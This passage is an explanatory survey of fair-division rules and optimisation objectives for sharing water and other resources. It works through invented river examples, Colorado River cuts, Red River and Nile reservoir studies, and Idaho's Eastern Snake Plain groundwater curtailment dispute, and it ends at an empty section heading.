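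With equal weights, the irrigators get 80 units, the town 20 and the community nothing. If need counts double, the irrigators get 60, the town 40 and the community still nothing. The method turns a small difference in points into a very large difference in water, at least in a single round.

The users set the weights by voting. *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024) explains that after each round, every agent ranks the grounds by how well it did under them, and the grounds earn points from these rankings. Grounds with more points than average gain weight and those with fewer lose it. In the river example, need would receive 6.5 points, membership 6 and contribution 5.5, so need would count for more in the next round and contribution for less. The agents vote purely out of self-interest, but no ground can gain much weight unless it suits several of them.

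Three of the full system's eight ranking functions represent equality. They favour agents that have received little so far, have rarely received any or have become dissatisfied. In the river example, they would soon rank the community first.

Pitt and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents that always needed more than they could produce. Some cheated, for example by taking more than the system had given them. Agents that stayed dissatisfied for too long left the group. The researchers compared voted weights with fixed weights and with rationing, which gives each agent an equal share up to the amount it requested. They measured fairness with the Gini index, which is 0 when every agent has received the same fraction of its total requests and rises with inequality.

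Only the version that used all the grounds and weighted them by vote produced a lasting group and benefited the agents that obeyed the rules. It was also the fairest version, and the obedient agents preferred to join groups that used it. Its allocations were often quite unfair in a single round but very fair when added up over many rounds. Pitt and Diaconescu add in *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources* that the method could be fairer than random assignment or a strict queue.

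These results show that the method can keep a group of programs together, but not that farmers or householders would accept it. Pitt and Diaconescu warn that people may prefer a stable, somewhat unfair arrangement to a fair one that keeps changing. Fairness over many rounds also does little for a user who cannot survive a bad round. An orchard may die after a summer without water, whereas a computer waiting for processing time is only delayed.

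The system treats the agents with the smallest average requests as the neediest, which discourages exaggeration because an agent that keeps asking for more falls in the ranking. But this measure of need makes sense only if everyone's needs are about equal in the long run. Among real households, it would rank a family of eight below a single person and penalise anyone who runs medical equipment at home. Voting on the weights also has a weakness, because a district that registers as forty farms would get forty votes.

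A later simulation also suggests that points are not the best way to equalise shares. *A Comparative Analysis of Fairness and Satisfaction in Multi-Agent Resource Allocation* (2025) compares the points method with one that clusters agents with similar needs and divides the resource among the clusters. Clustering spread the resource more equally, but the points method met more of the agents' needs.

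### Paying with tokens instead of money

When the same users share a resource repeatedly, an artificial currency is another way to learn what they need. Since 2005, Feeding America, a network of American food banks, has used one that the economist Canice Prendergast helped design. Before that, headquarters offered food to members in turn, without knowing what each already had in its warehouse. Members now bid for loads of donated food with points called shares, which are worthless outside the system. Food banks that serve more poor people receive more shares. Researchers have proposed similar "karma" schemes for traffic and electric-car charging, in which a user who gives way earns points from the user who goes first.

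An invented example shows why this can work. Two farms share a canal with one spare turn of water in each of two weeks. Farm A would lose crops worth 10 if it missed the turn in week one, or 2 if it missed the turn in week two. Farm B would lose 3 or 8. Each farm has 10 tokens to bid across the two weeks. A bids 8 and then 2, while B bids 3 and then 7, so A wins the first turn and B the second. Together they lose crops worth 5, compared with 18 if the turns had gone the other way. Neither farm had to prove its losses, and treating both weeks as equally urgent would have weakened its bid in the week that mattered more.

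Token bids show when a user needs the resource most, but not whether one user needs it more than another. If B's losses were a hundred times larger in both weeks, its bids would be the same. Someone still has to decide how many tokens each user receives, and that decision is itself a sharing rule. A household that needs power for a dialysis machine every night has no easy week in which to save tokens. In a drought, everyone's worst week may be the same, in which case trading turns helps little. Large organisations can also pay staff to study the bidding. If users can sell tokens for cash, the rich can buy priority, which the tokens were meant to prevent.

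Tokens also don't suit people who need a resource only once, such as refugees awaiting a place to settle. *Fair Online Resource Allocation* (En, Faenza and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different safeguard for people who arrive in batches. Officials define a distance between any two people, and the more alike two people in a batch are, the closer their expected outcomes must be. The system then assigns places by lottery within those limits. The paper proves a limit on how much this requirement can reduce total benefit. In tests on survey data about refugees in Kenya, Uganda and Ethiopia, the reduction was often small. But the guarantee does not cover similar families who arrive in different batches, and the officials who define the distance decide which differences between people count.

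### Which rules people accept

Laboratory experiments have not shown a clear preference for any one rule. In studies that Thomson reviews, people who judged a dispute as outsiders tended to prefer the proportional rule, especially when the claims were similar in size. Pairs who had to negotiate over real money ended up closer to equal awards. Preferences also depended on the scenario. People favoured nearly proportional shares when investors were dividing what remained of a failed firm, and more equal shares when pensioners faced a shortfall. A water agency that consults the public could therefore get different answers depending on whether it describes the river as an investment or a necessity, so it would be wise to try both.

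Water comes with a history of use, unlike the money people divide in laboratory experiments. In *Fair allocation rules for the commons*, Kervinio, Ouvrard and Reynaud surveyed people on what they consider fair in sharing water. Respondents were strongly attached to historical rights and disliked exchanging water, though there were also signs that reasoning or a different description could change their minds.

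Parties attached to their existing shares can block any new rule. Sarva (2021), in *Operationalising stability and fairness in transboundary water resource allocations*, modelled seven uses of the Lower Susquehanna River in the eastern United States, including city water supply, hydropower, a nuclear plant and the environment. Every efficient allocation was stable if failure to agree left everyone with nothing, but no allocation was stable with all seven parties taking part if failure left the current operating policy in place. The model assumes that the parties are equally powerful, which is seldom true, but its results suggest that a fair formula will fail if a party with a veto does better under the current policy.

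The Colorado River shows how far a negotiated division can be from what any textbook rule would produce. In a normal year Arizona is entitled to 2.8 million acre-feet, California to 4.4 million and Nevada to 300,000. The 2027–28 guidelines cut the three states' total by 1.25 million. The table applies each rule to that cut and adds two divisions described earlier, by legal priority and by agreement among the states.

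| Cut in acre-feet | Arizona | California | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 467,000 | 733,000 | 50,000 |
| Equal awards | 0 | 1,250,000 | 0 |
| Equal losses | 475,000 | 475,000 | 300,000 |
| Talmud rule | 550,000 | 550,000 | 150,000 |
| Legal priority, as modelled | 1,161,000 | 0 | 89,000 |
| Division if the states agree | 760,000 | 440,000 | 50,000 |

The equal-losses and equal-awards rules give the most extreme results. The first would take all of Nevada's water, and the second would put the whole cut on California. Both rules treat each state as a single claimant, whatever its size.

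Nevada's negotiated cut is exactly proportional. Arizona's and California's cuts are about two-fifths of the way from the proportional rule to legal priority, though the negotiators may not have used such a formula. California offered to give up water it could have kept under the modelled version of priority, and a program that strictly applied either rule would not have produced that compromise.

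## Writing the objective: weights, prices and trade-offs

Many allocation programs set shares by choosing the plan that scores best on an objective function, not by applying a sharing rule that a claimant could look up. The way a designer writes that function can therefore introduce a hidden priority.

### Maximising the total

Suppose a unit of river water is worth 3 to the town, 2 to the irrigators and 1 to the older community, whose uses include fishing and ceremonies that markets price poorly. If their shares are $x_T$, $x_I$ and $x_C$, a designer who wants the greatest total value would write

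$$\text{maximise } 3x_T + 2x_I + x_C,$$

with shares that add up to 100 and never exceed a claim. The program gives the town its full 40 units, the irrigators 60 and the community nothing, for a total value of 240.

In this objective, a claimant's tenth unit is worth as much as its first, so the program meets the highest-valued claim in full before it moves to the next. If the designer had valued the community's water at 1.99, the community would still get nothing, but at 2.01 it would get all 60 units it claims and the irrigators would get nothing. Allocations change less abruptly in models where each extra unit is worth less than the last, but they still depend on the prices.

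Physical layout can have a similar effect. De Carvalho, Liu and colleagues explain in *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (2026) that homes far from a substation can usually connect less solar generation and must switch it off more often to keep the network within safe limits. An operator who maximises total output therefore favours homes near the substation, even though the objective does not include distance.

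### From the total to the worst-off

The answer changes if the designer adds up the logarithms of the benefits. A logarithm rises more slowly as its input grows, so giving one more unit to a claimant who already has $x$ units adds only about $1/x$ to the score. The score is highest when $1/x$ is the same for everyone, which gives each claimant 33.3 units. The prices don't affect this allocation, because $\log(3x) = \log 3 + \log x$ and no allocation can change $\log 3$.

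If the designer multiplies each logarithm by the size of the claim, $c$, then $c/x$ must be the same for everyone, which gives the proportional rule.

Adding logarithms ranks plans in the same order as multiplying the benefits themselves. Their product is called Nash welfare, and it falls to zero if anyone gets nothing. It belongs to a family of objectives with one adjustable number, $\alpha$. If $u_i$ is a claimant's benefit, here the price times the units received, the score is

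$$W_\alpha = \sum_i \frac{u_i^{\,1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \neq 1), \qquad W_1 = \sum_i \log u_i .$$

| $\alpha$ | Town | Community | Irrigators | Total value | Loss against the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (total benefit) | 40 | 0 | 60 | 240 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 220 | 8% |
| 1 (Nash welfare) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 200 | 17% |
| 2 | 25.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 | 182 | 24% |
| Towards infinity (worst-off) | 18.2 | 54.5 | 27.3 | 164 | 32% |

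Engineers call the last column the price of fairness. De Carvalho and colleagues note that studies of electricity networks rarely report it, and that nobody has a clear way to choose $\alpha$.

A low price hurts the community when $\alpha$ is below 1. It helps when $\alpha$ is above 1, because the community then appears worse off than it is. Only Nash welfare is unaffected. The price of fairness also depends on the prices being accurate. If a unit is really worth 3 to the community, equal shares are worth 267 and the supposedly best plan is still worth 240, so choosing equal shares raises total value by 11% instead of lowering it by 17%, as the low price implied.

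The trade-off between fairness and total benefit also depends on the time period. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, modelled a decision-maker, such as a lender, choosing among people from two groups. Requiring the groups' average scores to be nearly equal after a single round could eliminate almost all the profit, even when the groups started out nearly alike. Over many rounds, the loss was small when the decision-maker's choices helped people improve their scores. The model doesn't cover water, but supplying a community that has few canals might similarly look worthwhile over twenty years even if it looks wasteful over one.

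Designers can also attach weights to ranks instead of named claimants. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) use generalised Gini welfare, which sorts the benefits from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. Nearly equal weights come close to maximising the total, and putting almost all the weight on the lowest benefit comes close to leximin. They want the score to rise when a better-off party transfers some benefit to a worse-off one, which would leave a plain sum unchanged. They apply the formula to benefits accumulated over time, so two farms that take all the water in alternate years count as equal, though they would look completely unequal if scored each year.

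### Which comparisons an objective assumes

*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice of objective should depend on how far a designer can compare one party's benefits with another's. It draws on older theorems showing that, under a few standard conditions, each kind of comparison leads to a particular kind of objective.

| What the designer can compare between parties | Objective |
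|---|---|
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | The worst-off party's benefit |
| Gains and losses, but not overall levels | A weighted sum |
| Neither | Nash welfare, measured from a benchmark |
| Both | The average, plus a term that depends on inequality |

An agency that adds up dollars therefore assumes that it can compare a gain to the town with a loss to the community. The theorems don't make the weights equal either, unless the agency also requires that swapping the parties' names leave the result unchanged.

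The benchmark in the third row can itself give one stakeholder priority. Suppose it is set at the 35 units the community already uses and at zero for the others. Nash welfare then splits the remaining 65 units equally, so the community gets 56.7 units instead of 33.3. A lawyer might describe this as respect for existing use, but it appears in the program only as a starting value.

### How prices carry priorities

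Crop revenue is the most familiar way to price water in irrigation models. In *Integrating equity and justice principles in water resources modeling and management*, Yalew, Prasad and colleagues (2024) warn that maximising the return per cubic metre can favour commercial farms over smallholders, who contribute less to the national economy but matter greatly to local food supplies. Their hypothetical example has three irrigation schemes that together need 18.65 million cubic metres of water but can have only 15 million. One commercial farmer runs scheme A, a thousand smallholders run B, and two commercial farmers run C.

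The team's general formula divides water among schemes in proportion to any chosen measure. The table shows the results for three measures, with any water a scheme doesn't need going to the others.

| Millions of cubic metres | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 6.25 | 9.00 | 3.40 |
| Shared by crop output per cubic metre | 6.25 | 5.35 | 3.40 |
| Shared by total harvest | 6.25 | 6.06 | 2.69 |
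| Shared by number of employees | 4.00 | 9.00 | 2.00 |

Under the first measure, the smallholders bear the entire shortage. Under the third, they bear none of it.

In the late 1970s, a movement in the Indian state of Maharashtra called Pani Panchayat ("water council") allocated water by family size instead of price. Each family received enough to irrigate half an acre per person, up to 2.5 acres, whether or not it owned land. Labourers without land could take their entitlement to the farmer who employed them. Members agreed not to grow water-intensive crops such as sugarcane and bananas, which an objective based on revenue might well have favoured.

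Where no market price exists, economists often estimate what people would pay. A rich household may offer 50 for a service and a poor one 10, even if the poor household needs it more. Grid planners similarly assign a money value to electricity that customers don't receive. If they value an hour's supply at 10 for a factory and 2 for homes, a program that minimises the total value lost will cut off the homes first. An average value for homes also understates the harm to a household where someone depends on a ventilator.

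Discounting gives benefits less weight the later they arrive. A model with a discount rate $r$ divides a benefit that arrives in $t$ years by $(1+r)^t$. At 3%, a benefit 25 years away counts for 48% of the same benefit today, and one 100 years away for 5%. At 1%, the figures are 78% and 37%. Economists defend discounting on the grounds that money invested today will grow and that people in the future will probably be richer. Both arguments are weaker when the loss is irreplaceable, such as an aquifer ruined by salt water. An agency may list the claim of future households as "unknown" in its register even though its discount rate already gives them a weight.

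Units of measurement can affect how much each objective counts. *Nested algorithms for optimal reservoir operation* (2016) combines reservoir levels in metres, water deliveries in thousands of cubic metres and electricity in megawatt-hours for the Zletovica basin in North Macedonia. Without adjustment, the objective with the largest numbers would dominate, so the study gives higher weights to reservoir levels to make the numbers similar in size. Their size also depends, according to the study, on whether the model works in weeks or months. A programmer who changed the time step but kept the old weights could unintentionally shift priority between the reservoir and its users.

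Some objectives include income that doesn't exist. *A Multiobjective Water Allocation Model for Economic Efficiency and Environmental Sustainability* (Sultana, Rizvi and Wadhawan, 2026) reports that a widely used irrigation model let groundwater pumping fall below zero when crops needed no water. Because pumping is a cost, the model counted negative pumping as earnings and could overstate farm profits.

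### Weights for poorer claimants

Economists have a standard remedy for prices that reflect wealth. They multiply each group's benefits by a distributional weight, often

$$w = \left(\frac{\text{average income}}{\text{group's income}}\right)^{\eta},$$

where a higher $\eta$ means that an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer. Suppose households in the town and on the farms earn 40,000 a year and those in the community earn 10,000. The community's weight is then $4^\eta$ times everyone else's. At $\eta = 0.4$ its water counts as 1.74 for every 2 on the farms, and it gets nothing. At $\eta = 0.6$ its water counts as 2.30, and it gets all 60 units.

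The choice of $\eta$ is political, as critics object, and officials could pick whichever value gives the answer they want. Leaving the weights out is still a political choice, because it sets $\eta$ to zero, which treats a dollar as equally important to a poor family and a rich one. An agency can also infer weights from its past decisions, though this would repeat any bias in those decisions.

A better objection is that the agency should maximise the total and compensate the losers. The irrigators value the disputed 60 units at 120 and the community values them at 60, so the irrigators could pay 90 for the water and both would gain. But this works only if someone actually pays the community and the community's price was right. The survey by Kervinio and colleagues also found that many people dislike trading water at all.

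An agency that uses distributional weights could publish the allocation for a range of $\eta$ and show where it changes. In this example, the public would need to debate only whether $\eta$ should be above or below 0.5.

### Keeping the objectives separate

Designers can also avoid setting an exchange rate between the parties by giving each interest its own objective and searching for all the Pareto-efficient plans. A plan is Pareto-efficient if nobody can improve it for one party without making another worse off. *Multiobjective Direct Policy Search Using Physically Based Operating Rules in Multireservoir Systems* (2020) warns that setting weights before the search can prevent planners from discovering useful alternatives.

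This approach is most useful when some plans are wasteful. A badly run reservoir may spill water that could have served both farms and turbines, and the search will find a better plan. It helps much less when the only question is how to divide a fixed amount. If each claimant's share of the river is a separate objective, every way of handing out all 100 units within the claims is efficient, so the claimants still have to settle which one to use.

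### Four versions of the Red River problem

In *Rival framings* (2017), Quinn, Reed and colleagues tested how much the wording of separate objectives matters. They studied the four largest reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin, which generate electricity, supply water to farms and protect Hanoi from floods. Fuller reservoirs produce more power but leave less room for floodwater. The team didn't convert these interests into money, because estimates of the costs and benefits were uncertain and one interest might dominate a single total.

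They wrote four versions of the problem and ran a separate search for each.

| Version | How it scores a plan |
|---|---|
| Worst case | The average over 20 years, in the worst of 50 simulated 20-year periods |
| Worst 1% | The 1-in-100 bad result among 1,000 simulated years |
| Average | The average of 1,000 simulated years, except that peak floods use the worst 1% |
| Average with steady power | The same, plus an objective to keep hydropower steady from year to year |

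They then tested every plan against the other versions' objectives and on a set of simulated river flows 100 times larger.

The worst-case version reflected the agriculture ministry's wish for caution, especially about floods, and used a damage formula suggested by Vietnam's flood-control committee. Yet several of its plans failed to protect Hanoi from a flood of the size expected once in 100 years. Its plans tended to keep the reservoirs fullest and did well on hydropower under every version.

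Averaging caused much of the problem. A plan that causes 5 units of damage every year for 20 years has the same average as one that causes none for 19 years and 100 units in the last. The designers had tried to prevent disasters with a penalty that rose very steeply at high water levels, but this mainly made the scores unstable when the simulated flows changed.

The worst-1% version instead scored plans on each year's highest water level. Its plans kept the 100-year flood below 13.4 metres, the top of Hanoi's dikes, but gave up some hydropower. If officials had seen only the worst-case version and picked a moderate-looking compromise, they would have favoured electricity over flood safety without knowing it.

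The simulations assume a stable climate, so they don't show how the plans would perform on the real river. But the flood experts' own formula weakened flood protection in them, which shows that consulting the right people isn't enough. Few claimants have the resources to test alternatives, since the three later versions needed 1.7 million hours of computing. All four versions measure floods only at Hanoi, so none directly counts a flood elsewhere.

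### Who chooses the objectives on the Nile

The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam stands on the Blue Nile near the border with Sudan and can hold one and a half times the river's average annual flow there. Ethiopia wants electricity from it, while Egypt fears losing water in long droughts. According to *The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam* (Adja-Kwesi, 2025), the countries still had no binding agreement in July 2025, despite a pledge the year before.

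Basheer, Nechifor and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative adaptive management of the Nile River with climate and socio-economic uncertainties*, searched for ways to fill and run the dam from 2020 to 2045. Their program adjusted seven settings, such as the power target and the water released in a drought, and tested them under 29 climate projections. It had nine objectives, three for each country, including one for each country's national income (GDP). Ethiopia's other two were for electricity, while Sudan and Egypt each had one for electricity and one for irrigation.

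The search found 1,032 efficient plans. The team compared them with a proposal from talks in 2019 and 2020, which Ethiopia had rejected. The best plan for each country raised its GDP over the whole period by up to $15.8 billion for Ethiopia, $6.3 billion for Sudan and $3.0 billion for Egypt, discounted at 3% a year. But each of these plans reduced GDP in at least one other country. The team also highlighted a compromise that raised average GDP in all three.

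That compromise depends on a sharing rule. The researchers looked for a plan that gave each country at least 40% of its largest possible GDP gain. This resembles the proportional rule, with each country's best result as its claim. A rule that equalised gains in dollars could have picked a different plan, because the countries' largest gains differ so much. The team presents its choice as an example and says the countries should negotiate their own.

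Earlier choices about the climate projections also set priorities. Most of Egypt's gains and losses come in droughts, so averaging over many projections gives less weight to the years that Egypt fears most. The team created nine of the 29 projections itself, with declining rainfall, because climate models often predict uncertain rainfall increases over East Africa. Without those nine, droughts would have counted for less in the average.

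National GDP also adds together the gains and losses of different groups within a country. The dam will probably harm Sudanese farmers who plant on land watered by the annual flood, but a gain elsewhere in Sudan can offset their loss in the GDP figure. Basheer and colleagues acknowledge that other methods are needed to assess the effects on river ecology and on people who live along the river.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (2025), by another team, uses a different set of objectives for the same river: Egypt's irrigation shortage, the water level at Egypt's Aswan dam, Sudan's irrigation shortage and Ethiopia's hydropower. Choosing a plan by averaging the four scores would give Egypt half the weight.

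Leaving an interest out of the objectives usually has a larger effect than giving it a low weight. *Adaptive (re)operations facilitate environmental flow maintenance downstream of multi-purpose reservoirs* (2024) ran its search with and without an objective for minimum river flow. Including that objective worsened shortages for water users on average, but it also revealed some plans that protected the river while keeping shortages reasonable, which planners might otherwise have missed.

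The irrigation model by Sultana and colleagues, for the Barind Tract in north-western Bangladesh, sets the shortfall in river flow against farm profit, but combines all farmers into a single profit total. It covers nine major crops and leaves out the vegetables, mung beans and sesame that farmers grow for short periods between May and October. As a result, a plan could look efficient even if it hurt the farmers who grow those crops.

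### Who picks the plan

Someone still has to choose from hundreds of efficient plans, and a technical-sounding criterion can determine which one they pick. *Multi-Metrics Robustness Evaluation of Water Allocation Policies in the Nile River Basin* compares ways to identify the most "robust" plan, meaning one that holds up under many possible futures. The methods favored different plans, and an analyst could honestly call any of these the most robust. Minimax regret measures how far each plan could fall short of the best plan for the same future, and it selected a compromise because that plan had the smallest worst-case shortfall. A method based on undesirable deviations selected the best plan for Egyptian irrigation, while a third put the best plan for Sudanese irrigation among its top choices.

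This stage may also be too late to test for fairness. *Distributive Justice in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Znabei, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2024) compared building principles of justice into a search for plans on the eastern Nile with using them to filter the plans afterwards. The two methods produced significantly different trade-offs. Building in an objective based on equality, for example, produced a more varied set of trade-offs.

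A filter can choose only from the plans the search has kept. Suppose one plan gives three countries benefits of 50, 50 and 50, and another gives them 50, 60 and 70. An ordinary search discards the equal plan because the other is better for two countries and worse for none. That seems right if the numbers capture everything that matters. But if the third country could use its extra 20 to gain power over the other two, those two might have good reason to prefer the equal plan, which the search would already have discarded.

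Separate objectives therefore make some hidden priorities easier to find, though they don't remove them. An Egyptian or Sudanese negotiator can count the objectives on a list and ask for another, which is much harder with a single total in dollars. The negotiator could also ask to see the plans the search rejected, and ask each country to name its own test for choosing among the remaining plans before anyone knows which plan the test will select.

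## Allocating irrigation water: how the model of the water decides who gives it up

The searches on the Red River and the Nile compared plans using a model of the river, which must also accurately represent how much water there is and where it goes. This is unusually hard in irrigation, because much of the water a farmer diverts soaks into the ground and later reaches someone else's well or river.

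### What the model has to estimate

An irrigation allocation model usually has five parts, and an error in any of them moves water from one user to another.

| Part of the model | A possible error | Who gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Supply forecast, from snow, rain and reservoir levels | Too low | Older users, because newer users take cuts that turn out to be unnecessary |
| Losses between the river and the field | Too high | Districts with an inflated allowance for leaks |
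| Return flows, which run off fields or seep back to the river | Left out | Upstream users who reuse water that others downstream rely on |
| The link between wells and rivers | Left out | Well owners, at the expense of canals |
| Crop demand, from acreage, crop type and weather | Based on past use | Whoever watered most heavily |

Return flows, the diverted water that drains back to the river, are easy to overlook. Suppose the irrigation district on the invented river diverts 50 units. Its crops consume 25, and the other 25 seep back to the river above the older community's intake. The district then installs sprinklers, and its crops consume 35 of the same 50 units, so the community loses 10 units. A model that counts only diversions would record a gain in efficiency but miss the community's loss.

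### Idaho's old canals and newer wells

The Eastern Snake Plain in southern Idaho lies over a large aquifer whose springs feed the Snake River. Farmers there take water from the river through canals, and two canal companies hold rights from 1900. Many of the wells that pump from the aquifer are newer, and Idaho law cuts the newest rights first. In 2005 seven canal companies and irrigation districts, known as the Surface Water Coalition, asked the state to apply that rule to the wells, arguing that pumping had reduced the river's flow.

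Their request is still open. The Idaho Fourth Judicial District Court's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024) explains that since 2010 the state has handled it through a "methodology order" that officials apply each year.

1. In April, the Idaho Department of Water Resources forecasts the coalition's supply and demand. The difference is the predicted shortfall.
2. Staff run a groundwater model called ESPAM to find a cut-off date. If every well with a right newer than that date stopped pumping, the river would gain enough water to cover the shortfall.
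3. Owners of those wells get at least 14 days to show that they can make up their part of the shortfall under an approved mitigation plan. Anyone who can't has to stop pumping.
4. The department recalculates at least once, about halfway through the season.

In April 2023 the Idaho Department of Water Resources predicted a shortfall of 75,200 acre-feet and calculated a cut-off date of 30 December 1953. It did not shut the wells at once. Its *Post-Hearing Order Regarding Fifth Amended Methodology Order* (2023) describes the threat of a shutdown as what forces well owners to develop mitigation plans. The cut-off date therefore determines who has to help replace the water, even in a year when few wells shut down.

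### How much water the canals need

The department bases its April estimate of demand on a "baseline year". Until 2023 it used the average of the coalition's diversions in 2006, 2008 and 2012, which was 101% of the long-run average. It then switched to 2018, when diversions were 104% of the long-run average. The summer of 2018 was hot, and that was the only irrigation season from 1992 to 2021 with no rain between July and September. Staff also lower their forecast of the river's natural flow by one standard deviation. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, the river will carry more water than this lowered forecast in about five years out of six.

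The well owners objected that these precautions add up to an exaggerated shortfall. The department replied that the April prediction under the old baseline was too low in four of the eight years from 2015 to 2022, and would have been too low in only one with 2018 as the baseline. This is good evidence that the change protects the canals. But the comparison counts only how often the prediction was too low, and well owners are harmed when it is too high. A fair test would also measure the size of the errors in the other seven years.

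Idaho's courts have explicitly chosen to make newer water users bear the uncertainty, because a canal farmer who runs short in August has no remedy if the state shuts off too few wells.

Another advantage for the canals is harder to see. The department also estimates demand by dividing the water that crops need by "project efficiency", the share of a company's past diversions that its crops actually needed. Let $V$ be past diversions, $A$ the irrigated acreage, $n$ the past crop need per acre and $n'$ this year's need per acre. Then efficiency $E$ and demand $D$ are

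$$E = \frac{nA}{V}, \qquad D = \frac{n'A}{E} = \frac{n'}{n}\,V.$$

The acreage cancels out if staff use the same figure in both places. In a year when crops need a normal amount of water, a company's demand equals the amount it diverted in the past, including water lost to leaks.

The two sides nevertheless argued hard over acreage. The department credited the Twin Falls Canal Company with 194,732 acres, based on a map the company made in 2013. The department's own 2017 data showed 180,956 acres, about 7% fewer. The well owners themselves pointed out that a smaller acreage with the same deliveries would only lower the calculated efficiency, and the department agreed with their math.

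According to City of Idaho Falls et al.'s *Cities' Opening Brief on Judicial Review* (2023), filed by cities with newer wells, Twin Falls diverts about 1.1 million acre-feet a year and its efficiency has fallen to 35% or less. At exactly 35%, its crops would need 385,000 acre-feet of that water. If efficiency rose to 37.6%, the company could meet the same need while diverting about 76,000 acre-feet less, which is slightly more than the whole shortfall predicted for 2023. The cities' expert, Greg Sullivan, testified that the method rewards companies for diverting more than their crops need.

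The department reasonably answers that long open canals differ too much for a single standard of efficiency, as Sullivan conceded, and that operators must sometimes spill water to keep deliveries reliable. Managers also testified that Twin Falls lines and repairs its canals every year. But the formula would give a careless company the same credit, and the well owners must prove waste.

That burden of proof works much like a weight in an objective function. Anyone who wants the state to deliver less than an old right allows must provide "clear and convincing" evidence. The department used its 2017 land data to calibrate the groundwater model but not to reduce the canals' demand. This was reasonable, because the data left out fields that were dry in 2017 but could be irrigated again. The department also put estimates of well water used on farms with both wells and canal water into the model,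 but declined to count that well water against the canals' needs. The Idaho Department of Water Resources' *Respondent IDWR's Brief* (2024) argues that meeting the legal standard would require interviews with at least some farmers. The same kind of data can therefore help measure the effect of the wells without reducing what the canals receive.

### Stopping wells for one season or for good

The largest dispute was over the time period the simulation should cover. Before 2023, the department used a steady-state simulation, which estimates how much water the river would eventually gain if a group of wells stopped pumping permanently. It then switched to a transient, or time-varying, simulation, which estimates how much would reach the river during the current irrigation season.

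The results differ so much because groundwater moves slowly through the plain's fractured basalt. Jennifer Sukow, a department modeller, found that less than 15% of the eventual effect of a one-season shutdown reaches the relevant stretch of river within six months, and about 25% within a year.

| | Steady-state | Time-varying |
|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | Wells stay off every year | Wells stop for one season |
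| Share of the predicted shortfall replaced that season | 9–15% | All of it, if there are enough newer wells |
| Land left without water in 2023, as the cities estimated | About 75,000 acres | About 700,000 acres |

A rough calculation shows why so much land is at stake. In the state's models, pumping takes 42% to 46% of its water from the stretch of river that the coalition relies on. If less than 15% of that comes back within six months, cutting pumping by 100 units returns fewer than 7 units to that stretch in time. Well owners would have to give up more than a million acre-feet to supply 75,200. The rest would reach the river later, perhaps in a wet year when nobody needs it.

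The case for the new method is strong if the aim is to help canal farmers this summer. Idaho's rules require replacement water when and where the user with the older water right needs it. Under questioning, experts for both the cities and the well owners' association accepted that the old method would not provide it. If shutting off wells under a given cut-off date replaces only a tenth of the shortfall, canal farmers go without the rest.

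The cities answered that the method includes wells that did not cause the problem. Sullivan calculated that the river would have had another 75,000 acre-feet if wells dating from after the mid-1980s had never pumped, and argued that their owners should therefore make up the shortfall. The department replied that it can't allocate water according to what might have happened. All wells newer than 1900 affect the river, and the law requires the state to cut them in order of date.

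The well owners proposed keeping the steady-state cut-off and requiring owners of newer wells to provide mitigation every year, not only in dry ones. The department called the plan "lofty in its equitable ambition" but said it had no power to impose mitigation plans. It added that a permanent shutdown would waste water in wet years, when the Snake already carries more than Idaho's farmers can use.

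Sukow's presentation explains that steady-state simulations suit permanent changes and time-varying ones suit short shutdowns. Neither is wrong, and the choice depends on whether the state treats the falling aquifer as an emergency each spring or as a long-term problem that a smaller group must fix gradually. The courts' insistence on timely delivery pushed the department towards treating it as an emergency.

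The department did not apply a short-term view consistently. In an earlier case, it had drawn a "trim line" that excused distant wells whose shutdown would bring the older user very little water. This time it declined to draw one, because wells on both sides of the earlier line have a significant long-term effect on the river. It therefore used long-term effects to decide which wells to include and one-season effects to decide how many must stop. The rules give some support for each step, since they mention both cumulative effects and timely delivery. But together the two choices expose more well owners to cuts than either would alone. The department could have published the one-season effect by area, so that owners could see how much water their own wells would return within the season.

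### From the court ruling to the 2026 drought

On 30 May 2024 the department ordered the holders of about 6,400 groundwater rights newer than 31 March 1954 to stop pumping. The next day, the Idaho Fourth Judicial District Court upheld the 2023 methodology. Well owners had complained that six weeks was too short to analyse the final version before the hearing, and that two of their experts were abroad for part of that time. The court emphasised that the department has little time between the April forecast and the start of irrigation, and that the owners had known since August 2022 that changes were likely. In June the two sides reached a settlement for the season, and in November they agreed on a longer-term plan.

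According to Idaho Power, the utility that runs hydroelectric dams on the Snake, a settlement between the coalition and the well owners' association includes less pumping, support for a state programme to refill the aquifer, and deliveries of stored water to the canals. Agreements like this can combine quick deliveries from reservoirs with slow recovery of the aquifer, which a cut-off date alone can't do.

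The department still makes these calculations every year. In July 2025 it warned that Twin Falls might be short by 75,300 acre-feet (Wallace, 2025, *Idaho forecasts water shortfall for Eastern Snake Plain Aquifer*). By September it put the remaining shortfall at 63,700 acre-feet, including 59,600 for Twin Falls. Officials were bringing 743 water users into compliance with the July order and expected existing measures to cover the remaining shortfall (Sparks, *IDWR water rights*).

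In 2026 even the oldest rights did not protect canal farmers. In June, members of the Surface Water Coalition were sharply reducing their own water use (Ratliff, 2026, *Surface Water Coalition announces drastic water cuts*). *Idaho farmers abandon fields as worst water crisis in decades deepens* (Nelson, 2026) described the hardest water year in nearly 50 years. By August the drought had hit the aquifer hard too (Dawson, 2026, *Idaho's dry year hits Eastern Snake Plain Aquifer hard*). A deal between the state and Idaho Power spared more than 4,000 holders of Snake River rights from irrigation cuts that summer (Vaagen, 2026, *Snake River Trust Curtailments Avoided For The Summer*), but it concerned a separate dispute.

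When the aquifer's water level is lower, it feeds the springs less water, so the model may well predict larger shortfalls in future years. Idaho Power's slides already show a statistically significant decline in the water the river gains around American Falls, upstream of Twin Falls.

### Automatic gates and the end of the canal

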